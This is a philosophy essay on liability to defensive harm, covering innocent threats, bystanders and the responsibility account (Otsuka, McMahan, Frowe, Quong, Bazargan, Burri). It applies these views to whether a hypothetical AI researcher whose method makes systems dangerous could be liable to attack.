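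The word "normally" allows for cases where the person you kill would lose much less by dying than the person you save, perhaps because she has very little time left. Nobody in the restated argument is a bystander in Frowe's sense, so her claim that killing a bystander is always exploitative no longer applies. McMahan thinks Otsuka was wrong to illustrate his first premise with an exploitative killing. According to Bertram, Otsuka's paradigm case was a person who grabs somebody else and uses them as a shield against a missile.

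McMahan supports the restated argument by comparing four cases. In each, Murderer is about to kill Victim, and a third person, Shield, is present but not responsible for being there.

- **Shield Behind.** Shield is standing behind Murderer. Victim has a powerful gun, and the bullet that kills Murderer will pass through his body and kill Shield as well.
- **Shield in Front.** Shield is standing in front of Murderer, so the bullet will pass through her body before it kills him.
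- **Obstructor.** Shield is in front of Murderer again, but Victim's gun is too weak to shoot through her. He has to shoot her first, to get her out of the way, and then shoot Murderer.
- **Literal Shield.** Victim has only a knife. He can survive only by killing Shield and using her body to stop Murderer's bullets.

In Shield Behind, the shot that saves Victim kills Shield as a side effect, and her death comes after Murderer's. McMahan admits it may not be obvious that Victim must hold his fire, but he thinks a stranger clearly may not fire on Victim's behalf, because the stranger would kill one innocent person to save another, with no liability or lesser evil to justify it. Victim may then fire only if he has a special permission to favour his own life. Quong thinks people have such permissions, but McMahan and Frowe deny that partiality towards himself would entitle Victim to kill Shield.

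Shield's death is still a side effect in Shield in Front, since Victim does exactly what he would have done if she hadn't been there. But unlike in Shield Behind, the bullet has to go through her before it can save him. In McMahan's terms, her death is now causally "upstream" of the good result rather than downstream. He thinks upstream killings seem harder to justify, but he only assumes this for the sake of argument.

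In Obstructor, Victim kills Shield as a means rather than as a side effect, because he shoots her to get her out of the way. He doesn't use her, so this is eliminative killing in Quinn's sense. McMahan thinks it is even more clearly wrong than killing her as a side effect. Literal Shield is the only exploitative case. McMahan thinks it is worse than the others, but he sets it aside because killing the falling woman would not involve using her.

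Obstructor is the case most like killing the falling woman. Both killings are eliminative, and in both the defender kills an innocent person as a means of staying alive. If it is wrong to shoot Shield, it must be wrong to vaporise the falling woman, unless some other difference between the cases matters. McMahan also argues from Shield in Front that if it is wrong to kill Shield even as a side effect, it should be worse to kill the falling woman, because killing as a means is harder to justify.

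I think this answers Frowe's argument from definitions. Quinn's distinction separates the falling woman from someone you would eat, but not from Shield in Obstructor or the occupant of the alcove. Quong could still object that Victim needs the space Shield occupies, which would make the killing exploitative. Frowe can't make this objection because she rejects his view about space.

The repair is less successful as a proof that you may not kill the falling woman. Its second premise is that no difference between the two killings makes it easier to justify killing her, but an obvious candidate is that she is going to kill you and Shield isn't. Frowe thinks this matters because we must make greater sacrifices to avoid killing people than to avoid endangering them in other ways. The Shield cases can't settle whether Frowe is right, because Murderer is the only direct threat in any of them, and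 he is culpable.

### Coerced killings and a late surgeon

McMahan has two further comparisons that do include an innocent direct threat. In the first, a villain puts a gun to Victim's head and orders him to kill an unconscious woman. Most people think Victim may not kill her, although they might not blame him if he did. Now suppose the villain instead puts Victim at the bottom of a narrow well, throws him a weapon that can disintegrate a body, and drops the unconscious woman on top of him. Most people think Victim may now kill her. McMahan can't find a morally significant difference between the two cases. In both, the villain is responsible for the danger and the woman does nothing. The only change is whether the villain threatens Victim with a gun or with her body.

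One could reply that in the first case Victim would be using the woman to satisfy the villain. McMahan answers that Victim would be better off if she weren't there, since the villain would then have no reason to threaten him. This answer seems right if the villain wants this particular woman dead. If the villain only wants Victim to kill somebody, her absence might not help, and the two cases would be less alike.

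In the second comparison, a villain throws an unconscious woman down a well onto Victim, and the impact fatally damages one of his organs. A transplant surgeon arrives moments later and could save Victim by taking the woman's healthy organ, which would kill her. McMahan thinks the surgeon plainly may not do this. But on Frowe's view, if the surgeon had arrived a little earlier, he would have been permitted to kill the woman as she fell. It seems strange that her protection should depend on when he arrived.

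Frowe can answer that killing her during the fall removes a threat, while taking her organ uses her. McMahan replies with the case of a culpable driver who runs Victim down, damages an organ in the same way and then knocks himself unconscious against a tree. McMahan thinks the surgeon may kill this driver for his organ, just as it would have been permissible to kill the driver a moment earlier to stop the car. He argues that if timing makes no difference to what one may do to the culpable driver, it shouldn't make a difference for the innocent woman.

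This is much harder to accept than the Shield argument. Many people will balk at letting a surgeon kill even a would-be murderer for his organs, and McMahan himself feels that it is worse than stopping the car. He has to dismiss that feeling as mistaken, whereas in the Shield argument he could accept that using people is worse than removing them. The comparison between the two coerced killings supports his second premise better.

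### Which intuition should give way

McMahan finds the ordinary view that you may kill the falling woman intuitive, but he thinks the intuition comes from at least two mistakes. First, we confuse excuse with permission. We would not blame a terrified man for vaporising someone who was about to crush him, so we conclude that he did nothing wrong. Second, we overgeneralise. Most people who threaten somebody's life are culpable, and we apply our verdict about them to the rare person who isn't.

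Both explanations are plausible, but McMahan gives no independent evidence for either, and one could explain the intuition he relies on in a similar way. Most people we picture near a danger have played no part in it. Perhaps our reluctance to harm them carries over to Shield, even though Shield is contributing to Victim's predicament.

Otsuka himself saw that his argument could be used to support the opposite conclusion. The Moral Equivalence Thesis is only the claim that the two killings have the same moral status, so a reader who is sure that you may kill the falling woman could conclude that you may kill bystanders too. This conclusion is hard to accept in the original version, because Otsuka's bystanders included people whom you would be using. McMahan's repair makes it easier to accept, since the reader would have to grant only that Victim may shoot Shield in Obstructor, not that he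 may use her body to stop bullets. The argument now rests mainly on the intuition that it is wrong to shoot an innocent person who is merely in the way. It therefore works well against Frowe and Thomson, who share that intuition, but gives people who lack it no reason to change their minds.

The opposing intuition is strongest in the case of the child soldier. In McMahan's example, a boy is about to kill a soldier who is fighting in a just war. The enemy abducted the boy, brutalised him, lied to him about whom he is fighting and drugged him to suppress his inhibitions about killing. According to both common sense and traditional just war theory, the soldier may shoot the boy. McMahan's argument implies that he may not, if his own life is the only one at stake. Unlike the falling woman, the boy intends to kill, but McMahan thinks an intention has no more moral significance than the movement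 of a falling body if the person is in no way responsible for having it.

Bertram raises a similar case, a child whom adults have trained from birth as an assassin, and says that many people will find Otsuka's view of it crazy. In a comment under Bertram's post, Otsuka replied that a general policy of sparing such children might do too much harm, particularly in a war against leaders who would exploit it. Otherwise he thinks it "far from crazy" to hold that the target may not kill the child, provided the child could still grow into a decent person. The exception for war works like a lesser-evil justification, so it doesn't imply that the child has lost any rights.

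Otsuka also challenged his readers to say how killing the trained child differs from killing an adult assassin's innocent child, if that were the only way to stop the adult. One difference, by Quinn's distinction, is that killing the assassin's child uses him to influence his parent, while killing the trained child removes a threat. Otsuka would do better to ask about a child who is merely standing between the assassin and his target. Anyone who would shoot the trained child but not this bystander has to explain why it matters so much that the trained child would do the killing, given that neither child is responsible for the danger.

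### Being blameless is not enough

Otsuka's argument protects people who are not responsible at all for the danger they pose. It is fairly safe to infer that the hypothetical researcher can't claim this protection just because she is blameless. She was not physically forced into her laboratory or drugged. Otsuka counts people as responsible if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware that what they are doing is dangerous. The researcher meets the first two conditions, and whether she meets the third depends on what she knew about her work.

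In a 1994 article, McMahan argued that it is normally wrong to kill anyone who threatens others without being culpable, even someone who is morally responsible for the threat. This would have helped the researcher more than his later view, on which even the careful driver is liable. But McMahan has since rejected the 1994 claim, so anyone who defends the researcher by arguing that she is innocent, and that innocent people have the same protection as bystanders, is relying on a position he gave up.

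It doesn't follow that she is liable. Otsuka's conclusion about people who aren't responsible leaves open what to say about those who are.

If the researcher isn't responsible, perhaps because she had no reason at all to suspect that her method was dangerous, she is in a stronger position than the falling woman. She would be at most an indirect threat, since other people would build and run the system. Otsuka and McMahan would protect her because she isn't responsible, and Frowe permits killing innocent threats only if they are direct, so the dispute about the woman in the well wouldn't affect her.

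An AI researcher's responsibility could also change over time. In Barry's example, Ollie sits down on the path without knowing that a cart is coming. He then sees that he is blocking Vicky's escape and could easily move, but he stays. Barry thinks Ollie is now responsible for the continuing danger and can be liable, although he wasn't when he sat down. McMahan says something similar about a falling woman who could steer away from the man below without unreasonable sacrifice and refuses. By the same reasoning, a researcher who discovers that her method has made a system dangerous, and who could prevent the harm with a simple warning, might become responsible by keeping quiet. But she may be unable to end her part in the danger, as Ollie can by standing up, if the firm already has her method and her managers have decided to use it whatever she says.

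## Harming an innocent threat who may not be liable

Most people think the man in the well may vaporise the woman falling towards him. Many of them also find it hard to believe that she has lost any rights, since the wind caused her fall and she did nothing. Otsuka and McMahan agree that she has kept her rights, but deny that he may kill her. Helen Frowe tries to keep both beliefs by arguing that someone who is about to kill owes her victim more than other people do. Nancy Davis and Jonathan Quong argue that the man may give extra weight to his own life. Neither argument requires the woman to be at fault, so a critic might hope to use one of them against the AI researcher.

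### Stepping aside and firing the ray gun

Frowe compares the usual version of the case, Ray Gun, with four variations, which McMahan restates along these lines:

| Case | He dies and she lives if he | He lives and she dies if he |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Gun | holds his fire | vaporises her |
| Spacious Well | stays where he is | steps aside |
| Stationary Shield | stays on top of a shield | gets underneath it |
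| Existing Shield | removes the shield above him | leaves it in place |
| Flagpole | lowers the flagpole he is holding | keeps it upright |

Hardly anyone thinks the man in Spacious Well has to stand still and let the woman crush him. Frowe argues that the cases differ only in trivial ways, so if the man may step aside, he may also fire the ray gun.

Frowe uses a definition from Otsuka to answer the objection that stepping aside isn't killing. On this definition, you kill someone if you start or sustain a sequence of events that results in her death, or put her into one. The man therefore kills the woman in all five cases. He sustains such a sequence when he holds up the flagpole or uses a shield, and when he steps aside he starts one that ends with her hitting the ground.

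McMahan thinks the man kills the falling woman only in Ray Gun and lets her die in the other cases. To test this, he supposes that the woman threw herself down the well out of malice, expecting the man's body to break her fall, and didn't notice the flagpole. If the man sees her coming and keeps the pole upright, he has refused to save her, and she has accidentally killed herself. For Spacious Well, McMahan imagines a man who is standing safely to one side, moves underneath the woman to save her, then changes his mind and moves back. This man lets her die, because he withdraws his help before it could work. From the moment he is underneath her, his situation is exactly that of the man in Spacious Well, who therefore also lets her die. It makes no difference that the man in Spacious Well wants her to hit the ground, because one can intend to let a person die.

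Frowe's second answer is that the labels don't matter, because it would be absurd to let the man pull a shield over himself but forbid him to go on holding a flagpole. That would be absurd, but McMahan allows both. He only needs to distinguish those cases from Ray Gun, and most opponents of consequentialism already accept a difference between killing and letting die. So the sequence doesn't show that the man may fire.

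McMahan makes a remark in passing that may help Frowe more than the sequence does. He compares Ray Gun to a case in which two people need the same respirator and its owner shoots the other to stop her from stealing it. The owner kills the thief, but he also prevents her from saving herself in a way that would kill him. Similarly, the falling woman would die if the man weren't there to land on, so by killing her he takes only a life she could have kept by crushing him. By contrast, Shield, the innocent person standing in front of the murderer in McMahan's example, would be safe if the victim weren't there. This difference is a reason to think it is worse to shoot Shield than to vaporise the falling woman. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the drugged boy, who doesn't need the soldier to die in order to survive.

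### What a falling person owes

Frowe's main argument generalises Kamm's point that a falling man who could steer would owe you a larger sacrifice than a passer-by. We all have a duty not to kill, and with it a duty to make sacrifices to avoid killing. We must sacrifice more to avoid killing someone than to avoid endangering him less directly, which is why the woman in the well owes more than the man who blocks the bridge.

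Frowe adds that other people may enforce this duty. If the woman can't steer, the man below or a third party may inflict on her whatever harm she would have had to accept if she could steer. Frowe follows Victor Tadros in explaining how someone can have such a duty without doing anything. Tadros argued in 2011 that a person is responsible for what her body does because her body is her.

Kamm doubts that the falling man would have to steer to his death, and Frowe agrees as long as he doesn't intend the threat he poses. The duty therefore can't justify using the ray gun by itself. Frowe adds a lesser-evil justification and calls the combination a hybrid justification. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that death would harm the man and the woman by 100 units each, and that her duty requires her to bear 80. Only the remaining 20 units need a lesser-evil justification, and 20 is much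 less than the 100 units of harm that the man would suffer.

In a passage of *Defensive Killing* that McMahan quotes, Frowe writes that an innocent threat is "not liable to defensive harm" because she hasn't forfeited her rights, but that she "lacks a right not to be harmed" because the victim imposes only harm that she has a duty to bear. Frowe reserves the word "liable" for people who are responsible for the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader usage, on which a person is liable to any harm she has a duty to bear, however the duty arose. In that sense, which is closer to the one used here, the falling woman would be liable to 80 units of harm and would keep her right against the other 20.

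Agency still matters to Frowe in two ways. A threat who "has intentionally caused herself to threaten" must bear even lethal harm, whether or not she is responsible for her intention. If the drugged boy fits this description, the soldier needs no lesser-evil justification to shoot him. Agency also affects who counts as responsible. As Barry explains in *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, Frowe thinks a person who acts can still be wholly non-responsible for a threat if she reasonably believes that she could avoid posing it only by making a greater sacrifice than morality requires of her. For example, you aren't responsible for a threat to bruise a stranger's finger if you could avoid posing it only by giving up your leg, but you are responsible if you could save his leg by bruising your own finger and don't.

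### McMahan's reply

McMahan thinks there is no real difference between Frowe's claim that the woman lacks a right and the claim that she is liable, since she had the right before she fell and lacks it now. He accepts that someone can have a duty to bear harm without being liable. A passer-by at an accident may have to bear some injury to save the victim, but only if that injury is the lesser evil. Frowe wants the falling woman to owe more than the passer-by, although the woman is no more responsible for the danger. McMahan can find no basis for a duty that is greater than the passer-by's but less than a liable person's.

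He also asks what duty the man would be enforcing. The woman can't have a duty not to fall on him, because nobody can have a duty to do what she can't do. A woman who could steer and refused would violate a duty, but she would no longer be an innocent threat. Steinhoff (2014), in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, rejects this kind of argument. He grants that it can't be true that someone *ought* to do what he can't, but he sees nothing incoherent in saying that a soldier can no longer fulfil his duty. If Steinhoff is right, the woman's helplessness doesn't settle whether she has a duty.

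Tadros's idea about bodies doesn't help much. McMahan finds it unclear how the woman could be responsible for what her body does but not for the threat. Frowe might mean that the costs should fall on her, as an army might make an officer answer for his soldiers' crimes. But usually the officer could have done something to prevent the crimes, or the army wants to make other officers more careful. Neither reason applies to a woman caught by a gust of wind. According to McMahan, Tadros later accepted that it is generally wrong to kill people like her.

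In one of the strange cases McMahan uses to test the idea, doctors periodically remove people's brains while they fit their bodies with new organs. A villain steals one of the empty bodies and is about to drop it on somebody. McMahan asks whether the owner must make a greater sacrifice to stop this than she would if the body belonged to a stranger. He feels slightly inclined to say yes, but attributes this to squeamishness about being causally involved in a killing. He compares it to the relief one of his students felt when the family dog died on the way to the vet who was going to put her down. The case is a doubtful test, though, because someone who thinks the falling woman is her body might hesitate to say that the owner is her body while her brain is talking to people in another room.

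The objection about quantity is stronger. If the falling woman owes no more than a passer-by, her duty might cover 10 units of harm instead of 80. The man would then need a lesser-evil justification for inflicting the other 90 to save himself from losing 100, and he wouldn't have one. So the argument depends on whether Kamm is right that a falling person must do more than a passer-by. Many people will share her intuition, and McMahan's cases don't give them enough reason to abandon it. But the intuition would also have to support a duty that covers most of the harm of death, and Kamm's own doubts about lethal costs make that uncertain.

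Frowe's view also has an awkward consequence for strangers. Suppose a villain has knocked the man and the woman unconscious and is about to drop the woman on the man. A stranger can vaporise her without suffering any harm, but can't reach the villain. Frowe thinks that people are normally required to act on lesser-evil justifications when they defend others, so McMahan concludes that on her view the stranger must kill the woman. McMahan himself thinks the stranger may not kill her. Frowe could say that the killing is optional, but she would still have to permit it.

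Frowe also has to explain why the woman may not shoot first. Once the man raises his ray gun, he is about to harm an innocent person's body too. Frowe would presumably reply that he is acting permissibly, but McMahan thinks the only difference between them is that the woman threatened first. Kamm accepts that who threatened first matters, because the falling person is somewhere she shouldn't be. McMahan answers that the woman is no more responsible for threatening first than she is for threatening at all.

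### Permission to put yourself first

On Davis and Quong's view, the man may infringe the falling woman's right because his own life matters more to him than hers does. They don't claim that she owes him anything special. Philosophers call this kind of permission agent-relative, or a prerogative, because it depends on who is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Samuel Scheffler, who used such prerogatives to explain why we may refuse to help others when helping would require a large sacrifice. Shelly Kagan objected that if you may give your own interests extra weight, it is hard to see why that would let you refuse to help people but never harm them. Quong and others accept the consequence Kagan raised, that this extra weight can sometimes permit harming people.

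This would explain why a victim may defend himself against the falling woman, the careful driver or the phone user even if none of them is liable, but it also means that each of them may fight back. Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, calls this the Symmetry Problem. It is a serious problem when the attacker is a murderer, but easier to accept when the threat is a woman falling down a well. Steinhoff also thinks both sides may fight, but for a different reason. He thinks that when two innocent people can't both survive, each loses the claim against being killed and keeps only a liberty to defend himself, just as two walkers may both reach for the same shell. He therefore considers both people liable, while Quong considers neither liable.

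Quong supports the permission with a case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill your child and you can divert it onto a track where a man is trapped. He thinks you may divert it, although you would infringe the man's right. Steinhoff agrees, but because parents have a duty to protect their children, not because you value your child so highly. You would have that duty even if you secretly wanted the child dead to get the family money. You have no such duty to yourself. Diverting the trolley also only redirects an existing danger, whereas a man who fires a ray gun creates a new one.

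Steinhoff suggests a different test, in which you adore a rock star you have never met and would die for him. He and another man are running from a tiger towards a boat that can save only one of them. The other man is faster, so you shoot him to save the star. You value the star's life more than your own, but it is hard to believe that this permits you to kill for him.

Thomson had already made several objections to Davis's version of the view:

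- The permission can't be unlimited, since a starving prisoner may not eat a baby. But if what matters is that *I* am the one in danger, it is unclear why I should be permitted to kill only people who will otherwise kill me.
- If the permission does have that limit, its defenders must explain why a third party doesn't have a matching permission to kill someone who will otherwise kill me.
- Whatever I may do to save my own life, I may surely do to save someone I love. If the permission extends that far, a man might be left without a defender because he was too boring for anyone to love him.

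Like McMahan, she suspects that people are confusing permission with excuse. She objects to agent-relative permissions only in cases of harming, and thinks they may well have a place when people are just distributing benefits.

Thomson's point about the bore is not decisive, because much of what we may do for people depends on whether we love them. Her question about the limit is harder. It raises what Lang calls the Over-Generation Problem, in which a permission to defend yourself becomes a permission to preserve yourself no matter whom you harm. Quong replies that self-defenders still face moral constraints, and he can protect the man on the bridge by appealing to his idea that people have a right to the space they occupy. But in his trolley case, his account doesn't protect the man on the side-track, who threatens nobody. Thomson thinks it plain that you may not turn a trolley onto someone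 like him to save your own life.

Frowe rejects personal permissions as a justification for killing innocent threats. More recently, in *Help!* (2026), she also denies that they explain the limits of our duty to rescue people. She argues that this duty is limited because we have only a limited duty to use ourselves as a means of benefiting others. If she is right, we don't need personal permissions even to explain the limits of the duty to rescue, the purpose that made them attractive.

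### When everyone is a potential victim

Applying this to the hypothetical researcher is again an inference. Frowe assigns the stronger duty to people who will themselves kill. The researcher is at most an indirect threat, so she would owe less. According to *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, Frowe thinks indirect threats must bear a burden that is "non-trivial" but not heavy. The researcher might have to give up a project, especially since the required burden grows with the harm at stake, but she would not have to give up her life.

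If a thousand people would otherwise die, Frowe's hybrid justification would rest almost entirely on its lesser-evil part, which could equally justify harming some people who have no special duty.

A personal permission doesn't require the researcher to owe anybody anything, but in ordinary cases very few people hold it. The man in the well has it, and perhaps so do the people who love him, but a stranger with a ray gun doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a dispute about whether the man could transfer it to somebody else. These limits keep the permission from becoming a general licence to attack.

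They stop doing so if the danger is a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Such a catastrophe has no third parties, so people who have never met the researcher could all say they were defending themselves. Even Thomson's bore would have defenders, since anyone who saved him would also be saving herself. Quong could accept this. On his view, a stranger lacks the permission because the stranger's own life isn't at stake, not because it would be bad for too many people to have it.

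But even if billions of people each have a personal permission to harm the researcher, together they don't have an impersonal one. Each person's permission rests on the extra weight he may give his own life, so he has to justify the harm by its benefit to him. If he appeals to everyone else who would be saved, he is offering a lesser-evil justification, which someone in no danger could equally offer. He would then have to meet the requirements of that justification, and the extra weight he may give his own life would no longer help him.

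The researcher would also keep her right not to be attacked, so she could defend herself, and she is a potential victim of the catastrophe like everybody else. People who trust her evidence that the method makes AI safer might reasonably think that an attack on her endangers their own lives, and they could appeal to the same permission to protect her. Quong's view might allow both sides to fight, but she would still have a complaint against her attackers, which she wouldn't have if she were liable.

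## When a blameless choice to run a risk makes someone responsible

Unlike the woman in the well, who did nothing to become a danger to anyone, the hypothetical researcher chose her work. According to Otsuka and McMahan's responsibility account of liability, a person can lose her right against defensive harm by making a choice, even if she is not to blame for it.

In McMahan's version, a person is liable if she is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and the action that created the threat lacks objective justification. A harm is unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. An action lacks objective justification if it is wrong in the fact-relative sense, meaning wrong given all the facts, including any she could not have known. So a careful person with bad luck can be liable.

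### The driver, the homeowner and the caller

In a case called Conscientious Driver, a pedestrian can save herself from a careful driver's car only by blowing it up with him inside. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people's lives.

In Mistake, a homeowner attacks an escaped murderer's harmless twin. Unlike the driver, he knows that he is threatening someone, and McMahan thinks this makes it his job to ensure that the threat is not unjust.

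In the Cell Phone case, a villain has secretly wired a caller's phone to a bomb. McMahan now treats the caller like someone who merely falls, but he used to think that anyone who causes harm by a voluntary act is responsible for it to some degree.

Otsuka's three conditions for responsibility (sound mind, control and awareness of the danger) explain the difference. The driver met all three when he set off, but the caller doesn't meet the third. McMahan's version of the third condition is easier to meet. It requires only that people know, or can see, that this type of activity carries a risk of serious harm, or that the person ought to have foreseen such a risk in the circumstances. On this version, a driver who never thinks about accidents would still be responsible for one.

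It is hard to say why the driver would be liable and the caller would not. A villain could have tampered with anyone's phone, so the caller also took a risk by using his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two differ only in how likely each was to hurt someone. If so, which of them loses his right not to be killed depends on a small difference between two tiny probabilities.

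Burri (2020) presents this as a dilemma in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*. She uses Thomson's example of a man who comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hall. One evening, through a string of coincidences, flipping the switch will cause a flash of lightning in a nearby house and kill his neighbour. Neither this man nor the careful driver could foresee the harm if harm is foreseeable only when it would come as no surprise, but both could if it is foreseeable whenever we can conceive of it.

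A numerical cut-off wouldn't help much. Suppose an activity counts as risky if an hour of it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming somebody. An experienced owner walking a gentle dog couldn't tell whether her walk counted as risky. There may not be a right answer, because the probability depends on which other dog walkers we compare her with.

To solve this, Burri asks whether the activity comes with duties of care. Drivers have to learn to drive, slow down in bad weather and stay sober, but nobody has to take precautions before turning on a light. By this test, driving is foreseeably risky and turning on a light is not. Burri adds that the harm must come from a danger that the precautions exist to prevent. If the noise of your engine gives a heart patient a heart attack, you aren't responsible, because drivers have no duty to guard against that. This gives McMahan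 a difference in kind between the driver and the caller, though he still has to show that it matters enough to determine who dies.

### Why the gambler should bear the loss

Defenders of the responsibility account usually appeal to fairness. In their view, the driver and the homeowner each took a risk with someone else's safety. The risk may have been reasonable, but it has turned out badly, and now either the person who took it or the victim must suffer. They argue that it is fairer for the risk-taker to suffer, because he is responsible for someone having to.

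McMahan accepts that the pedestrian could also have prevented the accident, by staying at home. He distinguishes the two because the driver exposed her to a risk of serious harm, while she exposed him to nothing comparable. He admits that this difference is "of comparatively slight moral significance". But two people can't share a death between them, so even a slight difference is a reason for the driver to be the one who dies. If the pedestrian could instead stop the car in a way that left both of them injured but alive, McMahan thinks she might have to accept her injury, particularly if it was not severe, and that killing the driver might wrong him.

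McMahan later extended this reasoning to threats for which several people are responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is fair for the most responsible person to bear the whole cost if it can't be divided. On this view, it would be fair for a researcher in a large organisation to bear the cost rather than a member of the public, even if she were only slightly more responsible, but a manager who knew more about the danger would have to bear it before she did.

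Quong thinks the driver isn't liable at all, because nobody has a right that others refrain from prudent driving, given its general benefits. Frowe replied in 2022 that the benefits of other people's journeys can't justify the risks of this driver's journey. Suppose that turning on a light carries a one per cent chance of burning someone. A surgeon who needs the light for a life-saving operation may take that chance, but her patients' lives don't justify a man in taking the same chance to light his hall. In the same way, the benefits of buses and deliveries don't justify the risk someone imposes by driving to the cinema.

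Frowe thinks the pedestrian can't reasonably demand that the driver stay at home, but she can demand that he not make her bear the harm his trip causes. People may impose small risks on others for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear at least the foreseeable harms themselves. That includes not fighting off a victim who redirects the harm onto them. Frowe points out that we already think this way about compensation. If a man's brakes fail and he crashes into a neighbour's fence, he can't refuse to pay for the damage on the grounds that driving benefits everybody.

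Frowe limits this kind of responsibility. She exempts people who reasonably believe that they could avoid posing a threat only through an excessive sacrifice, and she takes no position on burdens that nobody could foresee. Running a risk also doesn't make anyone liable by itself. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts other people at slight risk, but becomes liable only if the risk is about to turn into unjust harm and proportionate force against her would prevent it.

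### Liability without blame, up to a limit

Bazargan argues that acting rightly doesn't always protect people from liability, because the injured walker acts rightly in breaking the cabin window and still owes for it. This is a reply to the objection that it can seem unfair to hold the driver liable when he has done everything morally required of him.

One could object that someone can owe money afterwards without being liable to force beforehand. The cabin's owner may bill the walker, but may not use force to keep him out. Bazargan agrees, but thinks this is because the walker is permitted to break in even given all the facts. Given all the facts, the driver is not permitted to drive, because the car will kill an innocent pedestrian. So the reason for protecting the walker from preventive force doesn't apply to the driver.

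Someone might object that blameless people can owe money but can't be liable to bodily harm. Bazargan replies with an example of someone who negligently injures both himself and a stranger. If a court makes him pay for the stranger's surgery, he may be unable to afford his own and suffer permanent harm. This shows that a debt can have physical consequences, but it isn't a good example of liability without blame, because negligence is normally a fault. In a better example from Bazargan, you set off legal fireworks in your garden and take every reasonable precaution, but a stray rocket hits a passer-by in the eye. You plausibly owe her something, although this debt is also financial. Bazargan acknowledges that these arguments only answer objections to liability without blame and don't prove that the driver is liable.

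Bazargan also defends a milder kind of liability than Otsuka does. Otsuka thinks that even the blameless homeowner is liable to be killed if nothing less will stop him. Bazargan considers this draconian, because it ignores how responsible the person is when only killing will stop a lethal threat. Bazargan proposes instead that someone who is *n* per cent responsible for an unjust harm is liable to at most *n* per cent of that harm. The driver could then be liable to an injury, but not to death.

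Bazargan nonetheless thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if she has no other way to survive, because the driver is liable to part of the harm and a lesser-evil justification covers the rest. To take invented figures, suppose death is 100 units of harm and the driver is 40 per cent responsible for the threat. Killing him would infringe his right against 60 units to save the pedestrian from 100. But 40 per cent seems too high for a careful driver in a freak accident. If the figure were 5 per cent, killing him would infringe his right against 95 units, which is not much less than 100. So it is hard to justify, on Bazargan's account, killing the people it describes as only minimally responsible.

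### Whether so little responsibility is enough

Seth Lazar's main objection is that responsibility this slight can't override a prohibition as serious as the one on killing. The driver took a risk that nearly everyone takes and had extraordinarily bad luck. McMahan's best reply is that the driver's responsibility doesn't have to override the prohibition by itself, because someone will die either way and it only has to determine who. But a reason to favour one person over another doesn't usually remove anyone's rights. If a doctor gives a single dose of medicine to the patient who was slightly more careful about her health, the other patient keeps his right not to be killed. To show that the driver is liable, McMahan has to show that the slight difference in responsibility removes the driver's right not to be killed.

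Lazar also points out that the pedestrian could foresee that a runaway car might hit her if she walked beside a road. If she and the driver both took a risk, perhaps they should toss a coin to decide who bears the harm. Bazargan answers by moving the accident to a remote village where cars hardly ever appear. A driver passing through has some chance of hitting one of the many villagers, but each villager's chance of being hit is so small that going for a walk hardly counts as taking a risk. The driver alone is then responsible. This seems right about the village, but it leaves open whether the driver alone is responsible in a busy city.

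McMahan addresses the city case more directly by imagining that the runaway car is heading for another careful driver, who has taken the same risks with other people's lives. He expects most people to agree that the second driver may defend herself and that the first may not fight back. He concludes that luck can affect liability, because the two drivers differ only in whose car went out of control.

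Burri thinks this undermines the argument from fairness. She imagines a society where everyone has the same abilities, preferences and options, and drives about equally often. One evening, a driver loses control and endangers a pedestrian who would have made all the same choices. The pedestrian can object that the driver took a risk, but the pedestrian takes the same risk on other evenings. If the driver must die because her choice happened to be the one that went wrong, the same reasoning could apply to the man with the light switch.

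Burri also describes a disabled driver who finds walking painful, dislikes driving because of the risks, and lives near a pedestrian who enjoys walking and cycling everywhere. It seems unfair to make the driver pay for a gamble that she would gladly have avoided. Burri concludes that the fairness argument works only if several conditions hold:

- People have equal opportunities.
- They can reasonably avoid the risky activity.
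- They know in advance that they will have to bear its costs.
- Some independent moral reason favours making risk-takers bear those costs.
- People differ in the risks they impose, so that the risks don't simply cancel out.

These conditions don't generally hold in the real world. Burri finds it hard to believe that liability to defensive harm depends so heavily on how just a society is, and she leans towards the view that only culpable people are liable. Culpable people could always reasonably have acted differently, whatever their society is like.

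This is the most damaging objection because someone can accept that people should answer for their choices and still deny that the driver's choice is enough to make the driver liable. McMahan could stop appealing to the driver's gamble and rely only on the fact that the driver is the one who threatens somebody. But the falling woman also threatens somebody, so this would bring him closer to Thomson's view than he wants to be.

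Mistakes raise a different difficulty. Lars Christie and Victor Tadros both argue that the responsibility account is especially implausible when a person has evidence that she is morally required to act. Suppose the escaped prisoner is a notorious child-killer and the homeowner has a child asleep upstairs. Parents plausibly have a duty to protect their children from murderers, so the homeowner does what he has reason to believe he must. Gambling is normally optional, but he was doing what looked like his duty, and it seems unfair that he should lose his rights for that.

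Ferzan makes a related point about the original case, that the homeowner gambles with his own life if he doesn't attack. Bazargan replies that gambling with one's own life is different from gambling with someone else's, and that by attacking, the homeowner moves a risk from himself onto a person who may be innocent. That reply is good when he is protecting himself but weaker when he is protecting his child. A defender of the responsibility account could say instead that the walker would still owe for the window if he had broken in to save a dying child whom he had a duty to save. But we accept that debt easily because a window costs little to replace.

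Quong disagrees with Christie and Tadros about the parent, because the homeowner still treats the twin as if he had no right to live. Christie argues in *Mortal Mistakes* that Quong has no good grounds for treating culpability as irrelevant. McMahan rejects culpability as the test, but he concedes in his reply to Ferzan that using it is "not implausible". He also says that most people have only weak intuitions about the careful driver, and that we need a theory to guide us in cases like this. That is reasonable, but it means that the case can't provide much evidence for the theory.

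### What a researcher can be aware of

Applying Otsuka's conditions to the hypothetical researcher is an inference. She meets the first two, so the remaining question is whether her awareness of danger was more like the driver's or the caller's. The answer depends partly on what people in her field believe about the dangers of AI.

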